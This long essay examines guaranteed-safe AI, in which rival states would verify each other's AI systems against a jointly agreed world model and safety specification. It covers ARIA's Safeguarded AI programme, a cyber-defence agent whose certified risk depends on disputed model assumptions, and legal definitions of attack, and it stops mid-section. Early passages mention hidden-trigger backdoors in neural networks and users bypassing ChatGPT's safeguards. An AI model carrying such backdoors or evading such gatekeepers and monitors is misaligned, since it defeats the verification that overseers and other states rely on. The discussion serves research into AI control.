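# Jointly agreed world models as the reference for verifying what a rival's AI will do

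## Checking a rival's AI against a model both sides accept

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by mathematical proof. Engineers write a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system will act and a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A program then works out whether the system meets the specification, or how likely it is to violate it, and produces a proof that other people can check. Proponents of these proposals mostly have civilian uses in mind, such as power grids, cars and laboratories. Some also hope that states that distrust each other could use the method, since two governments that accepted the same description and specification could each check the other's AI against them.

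Suppose one state uses an AI system to defend its networks, and a neighbour fears that the system could one day switch off the neighbour's hospitals. The neighbour has no good way to find out the system's aims. A neural network's behaviour depends on a vast array of numbers adjusted during training, and even its developers have no dependable way to work out its aims from those numbers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which named and defined the approach, points out that testers can find bad behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer can also plant a backdoor, which changes what the network does when it receives a hidden trigger, and make it cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who lacks the trigger. This is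 a remote worry for a company's regulator but an obvious one for an inspector from a rival state.

So the neighbour might settle for proof that the system will not do certain things, rather than knowledge of its aims. The method suits this because it doesn't require the developer to train the network in any particular way, and the guarantee can hold even if no one can interpret the network.

### World model, specification and verifier

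For a driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the world model describes mathematically how the car's actions change the state of its surroundings. It covers how far the car rolls after braking, how much a wet road adds to that distance, and what a person at the kerb may do next. The safety specification states formally, in the model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. It might require that the car hit a pedestrian on no more than a set share of trips, such as fewer than one in ten million. The verifier is a program that uses the world model to compute or bound how well the driving software meets the specification. It outputs a certificate, which is a proof or bound that someone else can check.

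In one example, on driving, Dalrymple and colleagues add that the car should carry two precautions: monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road, and a backup controller with a smaller set of core rules that takes over when those assumptions fail.

Without a world model, engineers can verify only relations between the software's inputs and outputs, such as "if the camera shows a person, brake". Injury happens in the street, outside the software, so a specification about injury needs a description of the street. Similarly, whether a computer command is an attack depends largely on what it does to the system that receives it.

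A certificate is useful between parties who distrust each other because they can check a proof without trusting the machine that found it or the people who ran that machine. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but an AI system that nobody trusts can do it. The check can run on a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and can read.

While an AI system is operating, a component called a gatekeeper checks each action against the model and the specification. It lets the action through only if the check passes. If the check fails, a backup takes over.

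### The definition in symbols

Dalrymple and colleagues formalize this in an appendix. Let `A` be the set of actions the AI system can take, `S` the set of possible world states, and `O` the set of observations the system can receive. `Δ(X)` is the set of probability distributions over `X`, and `P(X)` is the set of subsets of `X`.

- A policy is a function `π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)`. It takes everything the system has observed and done so far, plus the latest observation, and returns probabilities for the next action. In the example this is the driving software.
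- A world model is a function `m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))`. It takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe next and what state the world will be in.
- A safety specification is a function `ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]`, where `Π` is the set of all policies and `M` the set of all world models. It gives each pairing of a policy with a model a value between 0 and 1.
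- A verifier is an algorithm `V_ψ : Π × M → P([0, 1])` that computes or estimates `ψ(π, m)`. Its answer may be a range, because the exact value is often out of reach.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is then the four things together, `⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩`, provided `V_ψ(π, m)` lies in some permissible set. In the car example, `ψ` could be the lowest probability, across everything the model allows, that the car hits no one during a trip, and the permissible set could run from 0.9999999 to 1.

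The specification takes the whole policy and the whole model as inputs, so it can cover more than a list of forbidden states. It can bound a probability over time, or compare outcomes under the policy with outcomes if the system had done nothing.

The paper's informal definition adds two conditions that are missing from the formal notation. The risk limits should ideally come from "collective deliberation", and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring where feasible towards including too many possibilities.

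The definition doesn't specify who chooses `S`, `m`, `ψ` or the permissible set. This matters little for a firm that answers to one regulator, but two states would have to agree on all of them. Here, a joint model is a world model that two or more states accept as the reference for checking each other's AI systems. The states could disagree about its vocabulary (which distinctions `S` contains, and so which conditions anyone can write down), its dynamics (what `m` returns), or the limits in `ψ` and the permissible set. They could also agree on all of these and still disagree about what actually happened.

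### Why the model returns a set

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to handle two kinds of ignorance, so they allow it to return a single probability distribution but don't require it to. The first kind is Bayesian uncertainty, where a person can defend a probability. For example, the maker of the car's brakes can use failure records to estimate the chance that they fail. The second is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where no probability is defensible. For example, nobody has records of how pedestrians will behave once they learn that driverless cars always stop for them.

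Where a single distribution cannot be justified, the model returns a set of distributions, called a credal set. The guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set, so the verifier in effect looks for the worst case. The paper suggests this approach for human behaviour in particular, because a model of people that was both readable and highly accurate would amount to a general AI system. It proposes listing the ways a person might act and requiring safety under all of them.

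Adding a distribution to a credal set can only make the worst case worse or leave it unchanged, and a model that rules nothing out will seldom support a useful guarantee. Credal sets are still attractive to rivals because a single set can include both sides' estimates when they disagree. How much this helps depends on how the rivals bargain over which distributions to include.

### Levels of rigour

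"World model" can mean anything from a learned simulator to the laws of physics, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. They rank specifications the same way.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Human judges go by their intuitions and preferences |
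| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, with tests against models that people made | Natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps AI-drafted, that human experts audit in full | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly abstract physical law | Logical formulas whose terms neural networks tie to the physical world |
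| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI drafts and humans audit, fitted together |
| 6 | (no such level) | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | (no such level) | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context |

Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. It runs from ad hoc testing through automated searches for failures to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure (level 9) and a proof short enough for people to read (level 10). According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

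The top two levels of world model look best for two rivals, because at level 5 there are no dynamics to argue about, and at level 4 both sides can appeal to the same physics. But according to the paper, that rigour is likely only for parts of a system. An engineer may be able to model a sensor at level 5, but not social phenomena. Even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical law.

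Most of what states fear from each other's AI would therefore fall around level 3, where human experts audit the model, and rivals would then argue over whose experts to use. The levels for specifications raise a similar problem. A narrow hand-written rule at level 3, such as "send nothing to these addresses", is clear but easy to get around. At level 4, a neural network decides which physical situations count as, say, a hospital losing power, and one of the rivals will have trained that network. The paper's test case is "harm", which it calls a vague predicate because people dispute the edge cases. (A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a state or a course of events in the model.) It also warns that measurable proxies for such concepts tend to stop matching the concepts once a capable system optimises against the proxies. "Attack" looks no easier to define than "harm", and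 states have more reason to dispute its edge cases.

### The claim about trust between rivals

Dalrymple and colleagues devote one paragraph to using this approach between states, which they list in their discussion as one of three benefits, alongside democratic oversight and lower long-run costs. They write that certificates can establish that a system conforms to "auditable-to-all-parties specifications" with minimal trust among the parties. They add that scholars of international relations regard such low-trust verification as critical to coordination. They cite nuclear treaties as the precedent, saying that states ratified several of them largely because each could verify that the others were not turning nuclear activities to military purposes.

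The argument is sound if two states accept the same specification and the same world model, because a certificate that either can check then removes one large reason for suspicion. But a state may carefully audit a specification's definition of attack and still reject it. The paragraph also covers only specifications, while by the paper's own definition a certificate holds relative to both a specification and a world model. If the states accept the specification but dispute the model's dynamics, they have not agreed on what was proved.

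The nuclear analogy is also about checking what the other side does once the terms are in place, and the paper does not discuss how the treaty parties agreed on those terms. Its eight worked examples, which include translating software, household robots, medical diagnosis and screening DNA orders, do not help much with this either. The data-centre example is the closest to arms control, since its specification includes compliance with caps on computing power, which a meter can measure. The example that would most clearly divide governments is a "climate agent" that proposes geoengineering schemes. Its specification is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, which leaves open whose climate has priority when the two sides' interests differ.

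### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most serious attempt to build the method has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper with Joar Skalse, designed it. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed demonstrating a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where the gains from full use would be worth billions of pounds.

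The thesis had an international aim from the start. Dalrymple wanted the modelling tools to be open-source so that they could serve as a "global assurance mechanism", which different actors would use to verify certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. The near-term plans were more modest. They included joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing, particularly with the allies and close partners exempt from ATAS, the security clearance that Britain requires of many foreign researchers. The criteria for early applications also excluded areas that lacked a solid informal scientific consensus.

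This rested on a game-theoretic argument for why rivals would accept the restraint. Two players each choose between a safe path and the mainstream path, which is a race. On the safe path, they use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of acute risk is over. An accident is worth 0 to everyone, and winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1. The safe path is worth a fraction α of that. α depends on how many years the restraint lasts and what share of unconstrained AI's economic value the safe systems earn meanwhile.

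In the thesis's worked example, the safe path keeps 16.9% of the value from the first 10 years and all of the value after that. Future returns are discounted at 5.33% a year, so about 59% of the total present value comes after the tenth year. The safe path keeps that 59% plus 16.9% of the other 41%, or about 7 percentage points, which makes α about 66%.

Whether cooperation is stable then turns on comparing α with the value of racing. Dalrymple takes even odds of accident and alignment as the least confident starting assumption. On those odds, a player who races against a partner on the safe path almost surely wins and can expect about 0.5. If both race, each wins half the time and can expect little more than 0.25, supposing that the loser keeps almost nothing. Three situations follow, provided accidents on the safe path are rare:

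- Below roughly 0.25, both players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. Dalrymple placed the current perception here, at 30 years of research and a 3% share, which gives an α of about 0.23.
- Between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, both would prefer mutual restraint, but each gains by defecting. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- Above roughly 0.5, neither gains by defecting from mutual restraint. This is a stag hunt, and cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player gains by departing alone.

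The programme aimed to move perceptions from deadlock to stag hunt. Dalrymple's theory of change required a global scientific consensus that the safe path would take under 15 years and earn over 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. He hoped that after a successful demonstration the world's experts would estimate about 13 years and 6%, which gives an α of about 0.54.

This account of incentives is clear and useful, but it is fragile in places that matter here. In a stag hunt, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so each player still needs confidence in the other. The result also depends heavily on the accident odds. The thesis includes a sensitivity analysis in which the same programme leaves the players in a prisoner's dilemma if they think mainstream accidents unlikely. Dalrymple also assumes that a player who loses the race to a safe design keeps at least 99% of what the winner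 gets, because such a design "would be multilateralist". That can hold only if the safe system's specification protects the loser's interests to the loser's satisfaction, which means the two players must have already agreed on something like a joint model.

The programme soon changed its original plan. By April 2025, nine UK research teams had funding for the applications side, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why he had stopped the machine-learning track just as it was about to choose a team. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities the track was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The money went into the modelling and proof tools.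 His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

Early in 2026 ARIA dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. On the programme's public page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency gives as a reason that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This bears directly on the game, because a gatekeeper reduces risk to the extent that people have to go through it. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, became director.

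In her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and that the programme will instead try to make society more resilient. This is her judgement about timing as programme director. The thesis offers no evidence that rivals could not agree on a model, and nobody had asked them. But the project best placed to seek an agreement no longer counts on one.

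The newer work follows that turn. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its *Safeguarded AI* call for further proposals opened on 4 September 2026 with a deadline of 31 October. Some of the original ambition survives in a smaller strand on institutions, where Ammann asks for ways to bargain over specifications when people's attitudes to risk differ. She also asks for proofs that remain convincing when one organisation passes them to another, without exposing secrets and with good reason to believe that they concern the system in question. Her examples are a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case and a team building on another team's component.

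## Why a guarantee holds only relative to its model

Suppose state A has an AI agent defending its networks, and the agent may disable foreign servers that send hostile traffic. Some of these servers are in state B. Criminals have hijacked them, but many still do ordinary work, such as running a clinic's booking system. The two states have agreed that the agent may have at most a 1% chance per year of knocking out a civilian service in B. They expect it to carry out 200 takedowns there each year.

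They disagree about one number, the chance `p` that a takedown knocks out a civilian service. A's engineers think it is 1 in 100,000, and B's engineers think it is 1 in 10,000. If takedowns don't affect each other, the chance of at least one outage in a year is `1 − (1 − p)^200`. That is 0.20% under A's model, which is well within the limit, and 1.98% under B's, which is nearly twice the limit.

State A can prove that an agent is safe while state B proves that the same agent is unsafe under the same specification. Neither proof contains a mistake, and each would pass the other state's proof checker. A has proved that the risk is 0.20% if A's model is right, and B's proof assumes a different model, so the results don't contradict each other. A better verifier wouldn't reduce the difference between them.

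Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a model err on the side of caution. B could object that A's model doesn't, but to show that, B would need to know the true chance of an outage, which is what the states disagree about.

Proofs in ordinary engineering are limited in the same way. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the onboard software that helped land the rover would not fail because of bugs in its own code. Their proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would not address the other 80%.

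### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can account for a model's unreliability, and they give an example in a footnote. In it, engineers prove that a policy meets its specification for `n` steps in the model, and they have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most `e` per step. They should then believe that the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least `(1 − e)^n`, because the model has at least that chance of getting every step right.

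The bound shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. If `e` is 0.001, the model is right 99.9% of the time at each step, but over 1,000 steps the bound falls to about 37%. An agent that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in 17 minutes. To keep the bound at 99% over 1,000 steps, `e` would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes that every error leads to a violation. Most errors in a model of B's networks would be harmless, so an agent with a bound of 37% might be much safer than that. But the bound also depends on assumptions that a rival would have reason to question.

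The allowance for error assumes a proof that the policy always meets the specification in the model. A's certificate shows only that the risk in the model is 0.20%, which leaves 0.80% of the 1% limit for errors in the model. Over 200 takedowns, this is enough only if the model understates the chance of an outage by no more than about 4 in 100,000 per takedown. If B is right, the model understates it by 9 in 100,000. So the allowance doesn't get around the disagreement, because A and B would also have to agree on the size of the error, `e`, and B would put it too high for the certificate to be useful.

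The bound also assumes that `e` holds at every step whatever has happened before, not just on average across runs. Suppose the engineers know only that, averaged over all possible runs, the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step. Every run of 1,000 steps could then contain exactly one failure, and the guarantee would be useless.

This matters more when an AI system is looking for the best plan, because its choices determine which situations it ends up in. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery agent trained mainly in the main corridor. The agent finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the training data did not include the forklifts that drive there. Even if the model were 99.9% accurate in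 the corridor, that would not show it was accurate on the shortcut. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety, and that errors can persist as a system updates itself. If they do, it is wrong to treat the chance of error at each step as independent of earlier errors.

Delgrange wants the verifier to certify both that the policy meets the specification and how closely the model matches the places where the agent operates. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the agent had enough data about it. This is a research agenda rather than a working system. He notes that existing methods for verifying a system while it learns need an accurate initial model, need to know the full dynamics, or don't scale. A certificate of the model's accuracy would be very useful to A and B, but the data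 for it would have to come from B's networks.

Another precaution is to let the agent run only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this because it is easier to prove things about short periods. The risk still accumulates across periods. If `e` is 0.001, a period of 100 steps has a bound of about 90%, and ten such periods together have the same 37% as before. Stopping between periods lets engineers correct the model, but only if A and B agree on what was wrong with it.

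Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, thinks monitoring the agent while it runs is an excellent further safeguard. But he commented in a discussion of the proposal that planning for it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but a guarantee that depends on a model needs something to check the model. In the takedown case, a monitor could check daily events, such as whether servers go down when the model predicts. It could not check the chance of an outage this way, because even on B's estimate there would be only one outage every 50 years.

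### Four kinds of disagreement

The dispute over `p` is about dynamics, meaning what causes what and how often. A and B could also disagree about vocabulary (what the model can describe), limits (baselines and permitted probabilities) and facts (what actually happened). Each kind of disagreement takes different evidence to settle, and sometimes no evidence would be enough.

If the states disagree about dynamics, at least one of their models is false. Observation could in principle show which, but ruling out B's estimate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 takedowns in a row without an outage, or 150 years. An outage in the first year would be more informative, because it is about ten times as likely under B's model as under A's, but A could still put it down to bad luck. Tests on a copy of B's networks would be much faster, if B supplied one and A believed it was accurate.

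The true chance might also change as people react to the agent, for example when pedestrians get used to driverless cars. Criminals who learn that A's agent avoids hospitals might start hiding behind hospital servers. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), accepts that the method is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. She thinks it is better suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

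A and B can disagree about a model's vocabulary even if everything in the model is true, because the model may be too coarse to express what B cares about. Suppose A's model records only whether each server is running. It might predict perfectly which servers will go down, but it has no variable for what a server is used for, so nobody could use it to write the condition "a civilian service in B went down". A could instead propose a cap on the number of servers disabled, but the agent could stay within the cap and still disable the one server that a hospital depends on.

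Dalrymple and colleagues require a model detailed enough to express the specification, but note that a more abstract one can be easier to verify. B could show that A's model is too coarse by pointing to two incidents that look identical in it, one that closed a clinic and one that nobody noticed. But the states can't determine from evidence which distinctions to include. They would have to decide whether a booking system running at half speed has been "knocked out", and whether a server is civilian if the army rents part of it. (States' legal accounts of "attack", covered in a later section, raise similar questions.) More detail also puts B at risk, because a model that records which servers its hospitals depend on also serves as a list of targets.

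The states could also agree on a true and detailed model and still disagree about limits. Suppose both accept that a takedown has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an outage. The annual risk is then 0.995%, just inside the 1% limit, and the two states' proofs agree exactly. If B decides that 1% is too high, measurements can't resolve the disagreement. B could point out that A tolerates much less risk from its own contractors, which might embarrass A into accepting a lower limit, but the states would still have to choose a number and decide what it covers. If the 1% applies to each agent separately, A could run ten agents that each have a 0.20% risk by A's own estimate, for a combined risk of 1.98%.

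Baselines raise a similar problem. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm based on a causal model, which is a set of equations for how some variables determine others. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse than the default.
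- Some alternative to the event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a takedown forces a clinic onto a slow backup system, an outcome worth 0.5, and that warning the clinic first would have led to an outcome worth 0.8. If the default is a clinic running normally, worth 1, the takedown caused harm. If the default is a clinic whose server criminals have already hijacked, worth 0.4, it caused no harm. The states could agree on every cause and effect and still disagree about whether the takedown caused harm. The authors call the definition a starting point and say that the default depends on context, but they don't say who should set it. A survey of hijacked clinics could show how well they usually run, but not whether B is entitled to expect more.

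Because the default is part of the model, a disagreement about what B is entitled to can look like a disagreement about how the world works. A state can also exploit this confusion. If B regrets agreeing to the 1% limit, it can raise its estimate of `p` instead of asking for a lower limit. Multiplying `p` by ten restricts the agent about as much as dividing the limit by ten, and A can't easily tell whether the higher estimate is cautious or tactical.

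Finally, suppose that a clinic's computers in B fail on a night when A's agent has carried out three takedowns. B blames the agent and A blames a faulty software update. They may also disagree about whether one of the servers was sending hostile traffic or someone had forged its address. Computer logs could often settle these factual disputes, but B has the clinic's logs and A has the agent's, and each could alter or withhold its own. Unresolved factual disputes also make the dispute over dynamics harder to settle, since the states can't use an outage to estimate `p` unless both accept that a takedown caused it.

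The verifier also needs to know the state of the world at the start, before anything has gone wrong. Dickson argues that collecting this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a formal model, and that for most AI threats it won't be available soon. Ammann replies that a model doesn't need complete data if it allows for a range of possibilities. It can include the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, and what matters most is that the claim is true. This is a good answer to Dickson's general point, but it may not help A much. If A doesn't know which servers support hospitals, a cautious model has to include the possibility that any of them does, and the agent may be unable to act at all.

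A cautious model also affects the two states unequally. Ammann gives the example of a test that would guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking whether its proteins could help it enter human cells. She notes that the test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. In that case society gets the extra safety and also loses the therapies, but in the takedown case B would get the extra safety and A would lose some of its defence. A model that covers both states' estimates therefore isn't a neutral compromise, and how many takedowns it would allow depends on how the states combine those estimates.

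### Does it help to make assumptions explicit?

Proponents answer the objection that models can be wrong by arguing that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". They add that if no one can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably no one can ensure it by any method. Ammann makes the same argument and adds that people can audit and improve explicit assumptions.

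The claim that other methods can do no better is a fair answer to critics who prefer testing, because testers assume that their test cases resemble the situations the system will meet and seldom write this assumption down in a form that anyone can check. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because the parties can often choose a different specification. State A could bar its agent from sending anything to servers in State B. Checking this would require a model of the edge of A's own network, not of B's hospitals. A would give up some of its defence, but the states would have much less to argue about.

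Writing the assumptions down still helps rivals, because it shows them where they disagree. Without models, A and B would argue over whether A's agent was careful or reckless. By comparing models, they can see that they disagree about `p` and calculate that the verdict changes when `p` is about 1 in 20,000. They then need to agree only on whether `p` is above or below that threshold, which is a much narrower question than whether to trust A's AI.

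It is less clear what happens when B rejects one of A's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the method to other safety-critical industries, where a developer has to state its assumptions and a regulator can challenge them. This works because the regulator can often keep a product off the market until the developer has a better answer. B can't make A change its assumption, and no authority has power over both of them.

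An explicit model also includes only what its modellers thought to include. B's experts can read `p` in A's model and dispute it, but they could read every line without noticing that a variable is missing. This is how the forklifts went unnoticed in Delgrange's warehouse. B knows its own networks better than A does, so it is most likely to spot a missing hospital, but it would have to reveal the hospital to correct the model. If B keeps quiet, the agent may choose an action that the model wrongly treats as safe.

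On the evidence so far, AI tools that write formal models don't solve this problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually produced models with correct syntax, but it remained unclear whether their meaning was correct. Such tools could write down many assumptions quickly, but each state would still have to check whether they were true.

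Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the modelling problem is solvable because many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. They reason that if such a system can exist, the world must be predictable enough for people to model accurately. But this argument concerns what is possible, and people are still far from building such models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them "challenging to construct". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* still treats it as an open question how to widen the range of systems that people can formally model. Even if A's agent could predict B's networks very well, its knowledge might exist only in a neural network that A alone controls. B would need a model that its own experts could read, test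 and accept.

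## What states mean by an attack

B's simplest demand is that A's agent must not attack B. To write that into a specification, the two states would have to choose among the legal terms "attack", "armed attack" and "aggression". Each belongs to a different body of law and has different consequences, and the same takedown could meet one definition but not the others.

### Attack, armed attack and aggression

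"Attack" is a term in the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which governs how the parties to a war may fight, whoever started it. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a soldier who returns fire is also carrying out an attack. An attack can be lawful, but attackers must aim only at military objectives, take precautions to spare civilians, and hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If A promised that its agent would never attack in this sense, the agent could not lawfully hit back in a war. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although lawyers regard many of its rules as customary law that binds every state.

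The term "armed attack" comes from the law on when a state may use force at all. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", a phrase the Charter doesn't define. The International Court of Justice gave the usual test in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming and supplying the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and the United States had argued that it was helping to defend Nicaragua's neighbours. The Court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that supplying rebels with weapons does not qualify. A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out.

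The Court set no numerical thresholds for scale or effects. In 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States, it did not rule out that mining a single warship could amount to an armed attack. The United States has never accepted the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack, and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. So A and B could both sign a specification that uses the term "armed attack" and have very different thresholds in mind.

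The UN began trying to define "aggression" in 1950. After work by four special committees, the General Assembly adopted a definition without a vote in December 1974, as Resolution 3314. Article 1 describes aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. Article 3 lists examples, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands.

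The remaining articles leave much of the decision to the Security Council. Under Article 2, the state that uses armed force first is presumed to be the aggressor, but the Council may conclude otherwise, for instance because the acts were not grave enough. Under Article 4, the Council may find that acts not on the list also qualify. The definition took twenty-four years to negotiate, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either kind of finding. An engineer can't write "aggression" into a world model as a condition if whether an act qualifies depends on a later vote.

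The terms "aggression" and "armed attack" also overlap. In 1986 the Court used the resolution's clause on armed bands to explain what an armed attack was. The French text of Article 51, which is as authoritative as the English, uses *agression armée* for "armed attack".

These terms don't cover B's most likely complaint. Suppose A's agent knocks out a clinic's booking system while A and B are at peace. The rules on attacks apply only in war. One clinic's outage falls far short of an armed attack on almost any reading, and nobody would call it aggression. B could still argue that A had violated its sovereignty, but A could truthfully certify that its agent had committed no attack. To protect its clinics, B would need a specification with a much lower threshold than any of these terms provides.

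### When a computer operation counts

None of these texts mentions computers. The most detailed attempt to apply them to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of lawyers led by Michael Schmitt wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual binds no state. Its Rule 92 classes a cyber operation as an attack, in the sense that matters during a war, if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Opening a dam's gates by computer is an attack because the flood can be expected to do such harm, but copying secret files is not. An operation that a firewall stops can still be an attack, because the rule concerns expected effects.

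The lawyers could not agree on whether a server is damaged if it is physically intact but no longer works. Most would count this as damage if someone had to replace physical parts to get it working. Some would also count it if someone had to reinstall the operating system or essential data. A few thought losing the use of the server was enough, whatever the cause, and others insisted on physical damage.

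Governments have since taken different positions. In a 2019 paper on international law in cyberspace, the French armed forces ministry explicitly departed from the manual. The paper counts an operation as an attack if the targeted system can no longer provide the service for which it exists. The loss may be temporary if the victim has to act to restore the system, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of armed conflict, reached a similar view the same year. It argued that if only physical damage counted, a belligerent could shut down a civilian power, banking or communications network without triggering the rules that protect civilians from attack.

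Israel disagrees that loss of function alone is enough. Roy Schöndorf, then its deputy attorney general for international law, said in a 2020 speech that a cyber operation is an attack only if the attacker expects it to cause death, injury or physical damage. Indirect harm counts, so cutting power to a military airfield could be an attack if it would probably make a plane crash. Israel defends this reading by arguing that Article 49 uses the word "violence", that armies have long jammed radios without anyone calling it an attack, and that states have not agreed to a special rule for computers.

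The United States prefers to decide case by case whether an operation is an attack. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that states should consider whether the effects are kinetic, the nature and scope of those effects, and how the operation relates to the armed conflict. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, defacing a government web page or briefly disrupting internet service would not normally be an attack.

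China and Russia have mostly disputed whether the law of armed conflict should apply to cyberspace, instead of saying what would count as an attack under it. In a 2019 submission to the UN, China urged prudence in applying that law and warned against recognising cyber war as lawful. Russia objected in 2020 that the law applies only in armed conflict and that information technology did not fit the definition of a weapon. It has pressed for a new treaty instead. Both worry that agreed rules would make cyber attacks look like an ordinary part of war. Western governments reply that, if war comes, civilians are worse off without rules.

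Suppose now that A and B are at war, and A's agent disables a server in a clinic. No hardware breaks and no patient comes to harm, but B's technicians need two days to reinstall the software.

| Who is asked | Has the agent carried out an attack? |
|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual lawyers | Split: no for those who require new physical parts, yes for those who accept reinstallation |
| France | Yes |
| ICRC | Yes, if A meant to disable the server |
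| Israel | No |
| United States | It depends on the nature and scope of the effects |
| China, Russia | Neither has published a test that would settle it |

Every party in the table could accept the same account of what happened to the server. A joint model could record whether hardware broke, whether the system needed repair and whether patients suffered, and France and Israel could each apply their own test to those facts. But they would still have to choose which test the specification uses.

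The threshold for self-defence is no clearer. Harold Koh, one of Egan's predecessors, said in 2012 that a cyber operation would likely be a use of force if it triggered a nuclear plant meltdown, opened a dam above a populated area or caused planes to crash by disabling air traffic control. These cases are easy to classify because a bomb could cause the same harm. France goes further and accepts that an operation causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack. NATO's members declared in 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger their mutual defence clause, and that they would decide case by case when it did.

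Recent diplomacy has not settled these questions. In July 2025 a UN working group open to all states finished four years of talks on the security of information and communications technology by agreeing to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The group's final report reaffirms that international law applies to what states do with these technologies, but sets no threshold for an attack. States also dropped a proposal in an earlier draft for a standing group on international law. In 2021 the centre in Estonia began a five-year revision of its manual, *Tallinn Manual 3.0*, partly to account for the positions governments have published since 2017. The revision can record where those positions agree, but it cannot make governments choose between them.

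### Agreeing on words: the autonomous-weapons talks

Governments wrote most of these positions separately, but in Geneva they have spent years trying to agree word by word on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. A Group of Governmental Experts did the drafting.

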